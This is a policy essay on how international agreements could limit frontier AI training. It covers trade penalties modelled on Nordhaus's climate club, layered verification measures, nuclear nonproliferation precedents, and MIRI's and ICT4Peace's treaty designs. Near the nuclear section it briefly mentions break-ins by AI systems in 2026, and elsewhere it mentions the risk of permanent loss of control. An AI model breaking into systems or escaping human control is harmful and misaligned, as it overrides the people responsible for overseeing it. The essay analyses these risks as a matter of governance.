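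*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) leaves open whether an institution could share systems powerful enough to affect international stability while stopping dangerous ones from spreading. It also questions whether access to AI would help poor communities more than other kinds of aid. For example, a government with an unreliable electricity grid might reasonably prefer aid for a power station to AI access.

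The risk depends heavily on what members share. Help with a crop-disease model reveals little that could be used to build a dangerous system. Online-only access to a tested frontier model is riskier, but the operator can watch for misuse and cut off users. Once a country has a copy of the weights, nobody can reliably take them back. Training methods may be riskier still, because they help a country build the next model as well.

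Supervised computing is a reasonable compromise, but if several members secretly combined their shares of the 171,000-chip pool, they would have enough for a frontier training run. The pool's operators would therefore have to check what each member was doing, and this inspection would again intrude on members' sovereignty.

Members may also disagree about where to put the chips, because a coalition would want them in a country it trusts, while the users would want them at home. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Those attacks may make a promise of computing time abroad seem less valuable.

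### Nordhaus's climate club

Penalties can also persuade countries to join, by making it more expensive to stay out. Barrett's model, described earlier, suggests that agreements on a serious shared problem stay small because outsiders benefit without contributing. *Climate Clubs*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2015), examines how a trade penalty might change this for climate agreements. In the club it describes, every member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum, and members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

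Members have more reason to impose this penalty than to carry out Barrett's threat to abandon the agreement, which would hurt them too. Economic theory suggests that a country can gain from a small tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested four carbon prices, each with 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent. A computer program started with a group of members and let randomly chosen regions join or leave together if all of them gained. It repeated this until no set of regions could all gain by joining or leaving.

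| Minimum carbon price per tonne | How many of the 15 regions joined |
|---|---|
| $12.50 | None without a tariff; all at 2% or more |
| $25 | None without a tariff; 9 at 1%; all at 2% or more |
| $50 | None without a tariff; about 3 at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | None without a tariff; about 4 at 9%; some stayed out even at 10% |

One of his examples shows how a tariff changes a country's incentive to join. Suppose all the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join too. Without a tariff, joining would cost the United States $8.2 billion a year overall. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off joining than staying out, because it would avoid tariffs on its own exports and collect them on other countries' goods.

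The club fails at $100 because cutting emissions that far is so expensive that most regions would rather pay the tariff. With few members, the tariff applies to little of an outsider's trade, which makes it even easier to stay out. A strict AI agreement could have the same problem, since a demanding cap makes members give up more without raising the penalty for refusing to join.

Nordhaus's results depend on the generous assumption that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs. He proposes changing international trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation, and warns that the plan could endanger the open trading system. He presents the model as an extended example, not a draft treaty.

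Nordhaus also leaves out payments between members because they can make a group unstable. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating and a majority can decide how to divide it. They might start with 100 each, but two could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third could win one of them over with a better offer, and the bargaining could continue indefinitely. An AI agreement that handed out computing time could face the same quarrels unless it fixed the shares in advance. Instead of using payments, Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from the full obligations until their incomes rose.

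Iverson (2024) extends the idea to a two-tier club. The United States and the European Union set a high carbon price, and other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. This cuts emissions four and a half times as much as no coordination would, but only a third as much as would be ideal. An AI agreement could similarly require more of countries with large data centres than of the rest.

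### What a club for AI could penalise

MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from countries that refuse its agreement, denying them chips, and restricting their supplies of raw materials. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify countries whose AI rules meet a minimum standard. Members would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries. Scholefield and colleagues compare this approach to the market rules in the EU's AI Act.

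Banning only AI services from outsiders would be a narrow penalty. Suppose an outsider sells members $100 billion of goods and services a year, including $1 billion of AI services. The ban would affect only that $1 billion, while a 3 per cent tariff on everything would come to $3 billion if trade stayed the same. Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of imports for a similar reason. The United States burned a lot of coal to make electricity but exported less than 1 per cent of that electricity, so such tariffs would hardly have affected its power stations. Likewise, the ban would not affect a defence ministry that trains a model for its own use, because the ministry exports no AI services.

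Bans on AI would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can see where a shipment of steel comes from, but not whether an engineer used a forbidden model to design a car. An open-weight model may be free to download, which leaves no sale for a government to tax or block.

Denying chips would hurt more, at least for countries that can't make their own, although China has found ways around the American controls.

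### Whether penalties could move the leaders

In Nordhaus's model, the United States joined under 70 per cent of the combinations that included a tariff, and China under 63 per cent. These figures are a poor guide to whether countries would join an AI agreement. In the example with a 4 per cent tariff, trade made a difference of about $52 billion a year to the United States, roughly a third of 1 per cent of its national income at the time. A government that expects AI to determine which country is strongest economically and militarily would accept that loss.

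The United States could also retaliate. President Trump has already threatened tariffs over other countries' digital rules. And members that banned American AI services would lose access to some of the best models in the world, whereas Nordhaus's tariff works partly because it benefits the countries that impose it.

China depends more on foreign chips, but it has been willing to keep Nvidia's out to help its own manufacturers. A broad tariff by the United States, Europe and Japan would hurt China more than withholding chips would, but China would probably retaliate, and it might see the whole plan as a trade war that uses safety as a pretext.

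Penalties also tend to work first on the countries that lose least by joining. The regions most likely to refuse Nordhaus's climate club were mostly those where joining cost most, such as South Africa, whose economy relies heavily on coal. With AI, countries close to the frontier would lose most by joining, and an agreement needs those countries most. An AI club missing two frontier developers may therefore not succeed, even though a climate club with 13 of 15 regions does. Nordhaus notes that a sudden catastrophic threshold, which his model omits, could make membership unstable.

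Trade penalties could extend an agreement between the United States and China to other countries much more easily than they could create one. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips rely on trade or technology from one or both of these two powers. These countries would find it hard to resist a joint threat to withhold that trade or technology, and Scholefield and colleagues think that common import rules in the United States and China would give others a powerful incentive to sign.

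### The gatekeeping objection

Smaller countries may see such a joint threat as proof that safety is an excuse for control. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that if a few countries set the pace and restrict everyone else, existing divides will widen and safety could become a strategy of exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He said decisions about AI's risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

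Dar also called for guardrails and for humans to control how quickly AI's abilities grow, but he wanted every country to help set the rules, under the UN.

The objection has merit because a freeze helps whoever is ahead when it starts. A country that already has a powerful model could keep using and selling it, while a latecomer could not train its own. The countries that set the cap could also keep it in place after the danger had passed.

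Stauffacher replies that safety rules should depend on "what systems can do, not who built them". By contrast, the NPT recognises as nuclear powers only states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. A rule based on capability would apply equally to American, Chinese, European and open models. Stauffacher also argues that nobody's development depends on being free to cause a global disaster.

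However, a rule that is worded the same for every country can still affect them differently. A cap on new training leaves existing models alone, so a fair rule would need to restrict dangerous models that the leaders have already built. Few countries have experience with such rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds bans based on capability in only a handful of the places it examined. It also finds that some countries, including France, Peru and Singapore, use only absolute bans, while others allow an activity under certain conditions. A treaty written in one form would not fit easily into the law of a country that uses the other.

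A second reply is that the countries leading in AI would give up the most. MIRI's draft treaty would require American and Chinese developers to stop frontier training, whereas the NPT let the nuclear powers keep their bombs while they discussed disarmament. This answers the charge of hypocrisy well, but it doesn't address who controls the cap. To share that control, smaller countries would need votes on when to raise the cap, or an expiry date that could be extended only with their agreement.

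### How much leverage each inducement has

The table compares the inducements for three kinds of country. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above and assume that most large economies other than the country being persuaded have joined.

| Inducement | Leading AI power (United States, China) | Supplier of key equipment (Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea) | State without frontier developers |
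|---|---|---|---|
| Shared compute, models and aid | Very low; it already has them | Low to moderate | High, if the funding is reliable |
| Ban on importing its AI services | Low; members may need American models, and Chinese ones are often free to download | Low; it mainly sells hardware | Very low; it has few to sell |
| Denial of chips | Low for the United States, moderate but falling for China | Moderate; it can withhold its own products in return | High |
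| General tariff | Moderate at best, with a serious risk of retaliation | High | High if it trades a lot with members |
| A vote on the rules | Low; it would have to share power | Moderate | High |

A training cap would reduce demand for what supplier countries sell, so they might want compensation or a promise that members would keep buying chips for permitted uses. South Korea, which makes much of the world's high-bandwidth memory, might also want to give other countries access to AI itself. Jahangir and Hendrix note that its president proposed a "Global AI Hub" at the UN in September, so that no country would miss out on AI's basic benefits.

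The Netherlands, which makes the world's most advanced lithography machines, does not set its own tariffs because the EU runs a common trade policy. Pressuring the Netherlands would therefore mean a dispute with all 27 EU members. But if the EU joined the club, the Netherlands would have to apply the club's tariffs too.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, and China would object if it signed a treaty as one. The World Trade Organization solved a similar problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI club built around trade could admit Taiwan in the same way.

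## Combining measures to cover the gaps

Some chips get past controls, inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and trade penalties work best on the countries that would lose least by joining an agreement. Governments therefore usually layer measures, combining several so that one catches what another misses. The benefit depends less on the number of measures than on whether a single event can defeat several at once.

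### When layers add up and when they fail together

Suppose a country that has not joined a training cap attempts a run that the cap forbids. As an illustration, assume that chip controls stop 70 per cent of such attempts, tracking chips from the factory to the data centre stops 50 per cent, and insiders warn other states in time to stop 40 per cent. If the three measures fail independently, an attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 per cent. Together the measures stop 91 per cent of attempts, compared with 70 per cent for chip controls alone.

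If measure i misses a share mᵢ of attempts, the share that gets past all the measures is the product ∏ mᵢ. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this rule to computer security and stresses that it needs correcting when the layers do not fail independently.

Chip controls and chip tracking could easily fail together. A country that makes its own chips doesn't need imports, and its chips don't appear in foreign manufacturers' records. Suppose this is true of a fifth of attempts. Only the insiders' warnings then remain, so the share stopped is

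0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 40% ≈ 81%.

The share of attempts that succeed has more than doubled, from 9 to 19 per cent. Even the estimate that 81 per cent are stopped may be too optimistic, because a government can choose when to act. If it waits until its own chip factories are running, the remaining measure will stop it only 40 per cent of the time.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show that the benefit of combining AI safety techniques depends on whether they fail together. If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10 per cent of the time, and using all ten is no safer than using one. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many share the same weaknesses. They advise researchers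 to favour techniques that fail for different reasons, often even over more reliable ones.

The same advice applies to the three measures against a forbidden run. A coalition could spend its money on better chip controls or on a new, fairly weak measure unrelated to chip imports.

| Measures in place | Share stopped if all fail independently | Share stopped if home-grown chips defeat two of them a fifth of the time |
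|---|---|---|
| The original three | 91% | 81% |
| Chip controls improved from 70% to 85% | 95.5% | 84.4% |
| A separate fourth measure that stops 30% | 93.7% | 86.6% |

Better chip controls are the better investment only if the country can't make its own chips.

Some measures also work only in sequence. Inspections stop a violation only if inspectors find it, a council decides to act, and the penalty changes the violator's mind. If the chances of these three steps are 70, 50 and 40 per cent, together they stop only 14 per cent of violations (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4). A treaty with inspectors, a council and a list of sanctions can therefore still provide only one layer of protection.

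Better algorithms are probably the most serious shared threat to the measures in an AI agreement. They let a smaller data centre do the same training, which weakens compute thresholds, chip controls and satellite searches together. A quarrel between the United States and China could end joint inspections and sanctions at the same time. Dung and Mai also count unwillingness to pay for safety among the failures that different safety techniques may share. Governments could likewise become unwilling to keep caps, inspections and chip controls all at once if the economic rewards of AI became large enough.

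### How governments layered controls on nuclear weapons

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, now has about 190 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea left. In the decades after the treaty took effect, governments added other controls as they discovered gaps in it.

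| Addition | Gap it addressed | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee (1971) | Suppliers could sell to states outside the treaty without requiring inspections | India's 1974 explosion |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975) | Countries could turn peaceful imports into bombs | Iraq's purchases of ordinary industrial equipment |
| Supplier rules on dual-use goods (1992) | Machine tools, lasers and other goods with civilian uses | A private network's sales to Iran, Libya and North Korea |
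| Additional Protocol (1997) | Inspectors concentrated on declared sites | Activity in states that refused it, such as Syria |
| Proliferation Security Initiative (2003) | States were unprepared to intercept suspicious cargo | Shipments on government ships and aircraft |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Many states had no effective laws against private traffickers | Trafficking where governments enforce the rules weakly |

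Canada had supplied the reactor behind India's explosion, and the United States had supplied the heavy water. Records published by the Wilson Center show Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitting to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards were "lousy" too. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then applied its export rules to every country without nuclear weapons, including NPT members. It also brought in France, which had not yet joined the treaty. Suppliers could thus restrain countries that had never agreed to limits of their own.

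The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules remain voluntary. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*, Russia sent nuclear fuel to India in 2001 even though 32 of the 34 members had said this would break Russia's commitments. The group's list of controlled goods also had gaps. Iraq belonged to the NPT and bought goods that were not on the list, so neither the treaty nor the list stopped it. Members extended the controls to dual-use goods in 1992, and in 2004 they agreed that any member could block an unlisted item it suspected was meant for a weapons programme.

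The Proliferation Security Initiative grew partly out of an incident in December 2002, when a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The search was legal, but Spain and the United States had no authority to seize the cargo, so they let the ship go. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) describes how participants in the initiative review their own laws, rehearse interceptions and consider letting others board their ships. The United States also signed boarding agreements with 11 countries, including Panama and Liberia, which register a large share of the world's merchant fleet.

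The Proliferation Security Initiative created no new legal powers and has no headquarters. Its *Endorsing States List* (2024) includes 116 states but not China, India, Pakistan or Russia. Nobody can say how many shipments it has stopped that governments would not have stopped anyway. Some American officials credited it with the 2003 seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya aboard the *BBC China*, while others said the seizure was a separate operation.

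Those parts came from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The International Peace Institute (2012) reports that the network's exposure raised fears that terrorists might have bought from it too. An agreement among states does little to stop a private seller if the seller's country has no law against the trade. Resolution 1540 therefore required every UN member to pass and enforce such laws.

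The sponsors of Resolution 1540 had to weaken it to get it passed. American drafts had called on states to "interdict" shipments, but China objected, and the final text calls only for cooperative action. APLN's *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, from a network of nuclear policy experts in the Asia-Pacific, criticises the resolution's demand for "appropriate effective" controls as too vague to work well. A rule that binds every country may therefore require less of each one than a rule that binds only the countries willing to join.

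### How much credit the nuclear controls deserve

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared, but the controls may not be the main reason. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out both sides. Optimists argue that inspections make cheating riskier, and that no country has built a bomb while under the treaty and its inspections. Pessimists reply that most members joined because they didn't want the bomb. CSIS thinks that the evidence favours the optimists, but that nobody can say by how much.

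Statistical studies have not settled whether the NPT reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 studies, of which six linked the treaty with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the pessimists' objection by comparing members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14 per cent for members and 6.65 per cent for non-members. Their comparison still can't fully account for governments that hide their intentions.

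It also measures only the effect of joining the treaty. Supplier rules apply to members and non-members alike, and Resolution 1540 binds everyone, so comparing members with non-members reveals little about the effect of either measure. Alliances are another possible explanation. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both discouraged their allies from building bombs, and American protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less need for their own. The controls probably deserve substantial credit, but much of the result may come from weak demand. Demand for frontier AI is much stronger, because it promises economic growth as well as military power, so the same controls would have to stop more attempts.

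The nuclear controls also share a weakness, since nearly all of them rely on the great powers. The Soviet Union helped found the suppliers' group during the Cold War because India's misuse of nuclear imports had alarmed Moscow too. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) sees less commitment to such cooperation among the major suppliers today. In 2008, pressure from one of them, the United States, was enough to win India its exemption from the group's main rule. The Stimson Center finds it hard to imagine the Security Council acting on weapons with the unity it showed in 2004.

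Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended their May 2026 review conference deadlocked over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Keeping the institutions separate has limited the damage, because inspections and export rules continue under their own arrangements whether or not such a conference succeeds.

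Almost every addition came after a failure: India's explosion, Iraq's secret programme, the *So San*, the Khan network. The world could learn this way because none of them led to a nuclear war. Chatham House expects that serious AI governance may likewise emerge only in response to a crisis. Waiting for one would be tolerable if it resembled the break-ins by AI systems in 2026, but not if it were the permanent loss of control that MIRI fears.

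### MIRI's agreement

MIRI therefore wants its layered measures in place before the first disaster. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also applies its training limits to further training of existing models.

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
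| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The last rule is needed because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download. Treaty members can't recall them, but they can try to stop anyone from improving them much.

Each of the other measures covers a weakness in the limits. A developer could hide a forbidden run, so members have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities, and must update a register of them every 90 days. The research ban addresses the risk that better algorithms will weaken the limits, and it bars members from funding, teaching or equipping the banned research in any country. The chip controls and protective actions described earlier are meant for countries that ignore these rules.

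Besides the Executive Council of the United States and China, the agreement has a Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and checks what they are computing. The council appoints the body's director-general for four years. The two governments also keep their own verification teams, and the body must give both governments everything it learns. Either government could still check for itself if the body missed something or came under the other's influence.

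This independence disappears when someone has to act on a suspicion. The treaty allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours, but the council must approve each one by consensus. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American site, and China could block one of a Chinese site. Inspectors would remain at declared facilities, but there would be none at a secret facility.

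The drafters sketch six phases, which they offer as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
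3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the pause to work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its social and economic effects.
6. The world builds superintelligence, using the solutions found during the pause.

The incident channel that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of phase two, but they have not yet done most of phase one.

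If the United States stayed out, very little of the agreement would work. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so even if every other country joined, the limits would cover at most 28 per cent. The members would also lose the cooperation of the American companies that design most AI chips. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers could in theory withhold chipmaking machines, chips and memory from the United States, but their governments rely on it for protection.

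If China stayed out, more of the measures would still work. The United States and its allies could limit their own training, inspect one another and restrict China's access to chips, and if everyone else joined, the agreement would cover about 90 per cent of compute. But that coverage would offer much less protection than it suggests, because China's developers are only months behind and the halt would have little chance of lasting. Inspectors could not enter China, and few people would believe a threat to bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed country.

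The agreement would hold up best if the absent state were a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition of the term. Here it means any state other than the United States and China that has enough technology, money or influence to affect an agreement. If a Gulf state with imported chips refused to join, members could stop supplying it with chips, and the ban on helping with restricted research would make it harder for that state to hire their scientists. The Netherlands' absence would be harder to deal with because it could sell chipmaking machines to other states outside the agreement.

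Taiwan might not have to sign. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

### The ICT4Peace design

Stauffacher proposes a less demanding system in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*. It has three parts:

- **A binding core:** rules against loss of control and against biological, cyber and military misuse, for the most capable systems only.
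- **Voluntary standards:** common safety tests, formats for reporting incidents and documentation of models, with countries recognising one another's checks.
- **National discretion:** each country decides everything else, including how people may use AI, what it may publish and how to support industry.

The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals, and the negotiations would take place in the UN dialogue. The OECD, the network of AI safety institutes and technical bodies in Geneva would work on the voluntary standards. Governments could start on these standards before they agreed on anything binding.

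Stauffacher's model is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system and left the rest of banking to national regulators. This is a good precedent for regulating only the largest risks, but a weaker one for a binding core, because the international standards for those banks have no legal force until countries adopt them into national law. Banks that want to do business abroad have good reason to follow the standards. A laboratory secretly building a dangerous system lacks that incentive because it doesn't need foreign regulators to trust it.

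The three parts also cover separate subjects within AI, so unlike the layers in the earlier arithmetic, they mostly don't catch one another's failures. If a country outside the core starts a forbidden training run, a common format for reporting incidents won't stop it. Stauffacher assigns the threshold to a panel but doesn't assign anyone to inspect data centres or punish violations.

The core's threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP is 100 to 1,000 times as high as the one in MIRI's ban. It affects only a few developers, which makes it much easier for governments to accept, but it leaves less room for error. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Epoch AI estimates, the panel would have to cut the threshold by a factor of ten every year to keep covering the same abilities, and some governments would object each time.

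The table compares what would remain of each design if one state stayed out and most others joined.

| Absent state | MIRI's agreement | ICT4Peace design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Limits and inspections in China and elsewhere; little control over chips | National rules, and common tests if American companies choose to use them |
| China | Limits and inspections among other members; chip controls on China | National rules, common tests, and a core that covers American developers |
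| Middle power with imported chips | Nearly everything | Nearly everything, but no way to put pressure on the absentee |
| Middle power that supplies chips or machines | Limits and inspections, but with a gap in chip controls | Nearly everything |

Much of the ICT4Peace design would still work if any one country refused to join, because those parts don't require consent. The voluntary standards could still improve products that billions of people use. But if the United States or China refused, the binding core would fail at the same point as MIRI's agreement, and it would have fewer measures to back it up.

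### Domestic resilience

A government can also prepare for harm without anyone else's permission. Domestic resilience includes defences against cyberattacks and diseases, and plans for responding to emergencies. It protects against accidents and attacks from members, non-members and criminals. In the earlier example, home-grown chips allowed 19 per cent of attempts to succeed. If a country could prevent half of those from causing serious harm, the combined protection would return to about 90 per cent. This is only an illustration, and it assumes that whatever defeats the other measures leaves the country's defences intact.

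Much of the work of defending against cyberattacks is routine. Operators of hospitals, power grids and banks need to install security updates quickly, separate their most important systems from the internet and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disrupted hospitals across England even though Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness it exploited two months earlier. AI can help defenders find such weaknesses, but it can also help attackers, who need to find only one that hasn't been fixed.

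Biological defence starts with making attacks harder. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. Laboratories can test sewage for new diseases, and governments can store protective equipment and pay for vaccine factories before they need them. Scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, but the first fully tested vaccines did not arrive until December. A more lethal engineered virus could do enormous damage in eleven months.

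Incident response requires deciding in advance who may disconnect a data centre, who warns other countries, and how hospitals and banks will operate if they lose the AI systems they rely on. MIRI lists exercises based on specific scenarios among the steps governments could take now. Stauffacher says that spreading computing across regions would help protect civilians from attacks on a few large data centres.

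MIRI doesn't think this is enough. It argues that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to use and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence wins in the long run, AI may be able to attack systems before anyone has secured them. MIRI also expects superintelligence to invent threats that nobody has prepared for, such as new methods of psychological manipulation. This prediction is hard to disprove by listing known threats.

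Resilience is therefore most useful against harms that are limited, recognisable and slow enough for people to respond. It can't help after a permanent loss of control, because the people meant to respond would no longer be in charge. It also wouldn't help much if a rival used superintelligence to gain lasting military dominance, which backup power and vaccines couldn't reverse. It can help more against an engineered disease, depending on how fast the disease spreads and how well the country has prepared.

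Even these defences are less independent than they appear. Many countries import their medicines, security software and AI models, and could lose access to all three during a crisis, when they need them. If defenders everywhere relied on the same few AI models, one flaw could also disable many countries' defences at once. A government that wants independent defences has to pay for duplication, such as a second supplier or staff who can do the work without AI.

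### The costs of overlapping institutions

Each new forum gives governments another place to avoid commitments. A country that dislikes inspections can join WAICO, which has announced none, and still say it supports international governance. Chatham House describes China strengthening its own parallel institutions while the United States builds Pax Silica around shared economic interests. It also warns that the UN's search for consensus can weaken agreements until everyone will accept them. A rival forum can still be useful when another is deadlocked. Australia rescued the nuclear test ban by taking its text to another forum, but India still didn't sign.

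Small governments may not have enough qualified people to attend every meeting, and regulators everywhere compete for the same experts. Chatham House notes that Britain gave its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, while industry estimates put spending by the largest cloud companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Five bodies with a few evaluators each could easily learn less than a single body that employed them all.

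Rules can also contradict each other. For example, Stauffacher would have development banks fund open models like Apertus. Judging by its size and training data, the largest version took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, six times MIRI's limit. A country that had joined both systems could not help train another model that large without violating MIRI's treaty. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention helps only partly. If one state has joined both treaties and another only one, the treaty they share governs relations between them, so the state that joined both may owe different things to different partners.

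Negotiators can reduce such conflicts by deciding in advance which rule takes priority. Resolution 1540, for example, provides that nothing in it changes states' duties under the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties or the responsibilities of the IAEA (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A new AI agreement could similarly leave safety tests to an existing body and concentrate on chips.

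False assurance may be the most dangerous drawback. Iraq's declared sites gave outsiders little reason to suspect how much it was doing elsewhere. CSIS reports that experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from its first nuclear test when the secret programme came to light. An AI agreement could similarly mislead governments. If they believed their measures stopped 91 per cent of violations when the true figure was 81, they might cut spending on defences or allow riskier training at home. Several overlapping bodies could make this worse if each assumed another was checking the hard cases.

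Governments could test their own system by trying to beat it. Participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative already rehearse interceptions, and the Institute for National Strategic Studies lists an exercise that the United States and Norway ran in June 2026. Members of an AI agreement could go further and pay a team to hide a few hundred chips from inspectors, then publish how long the inspectors took to find them.
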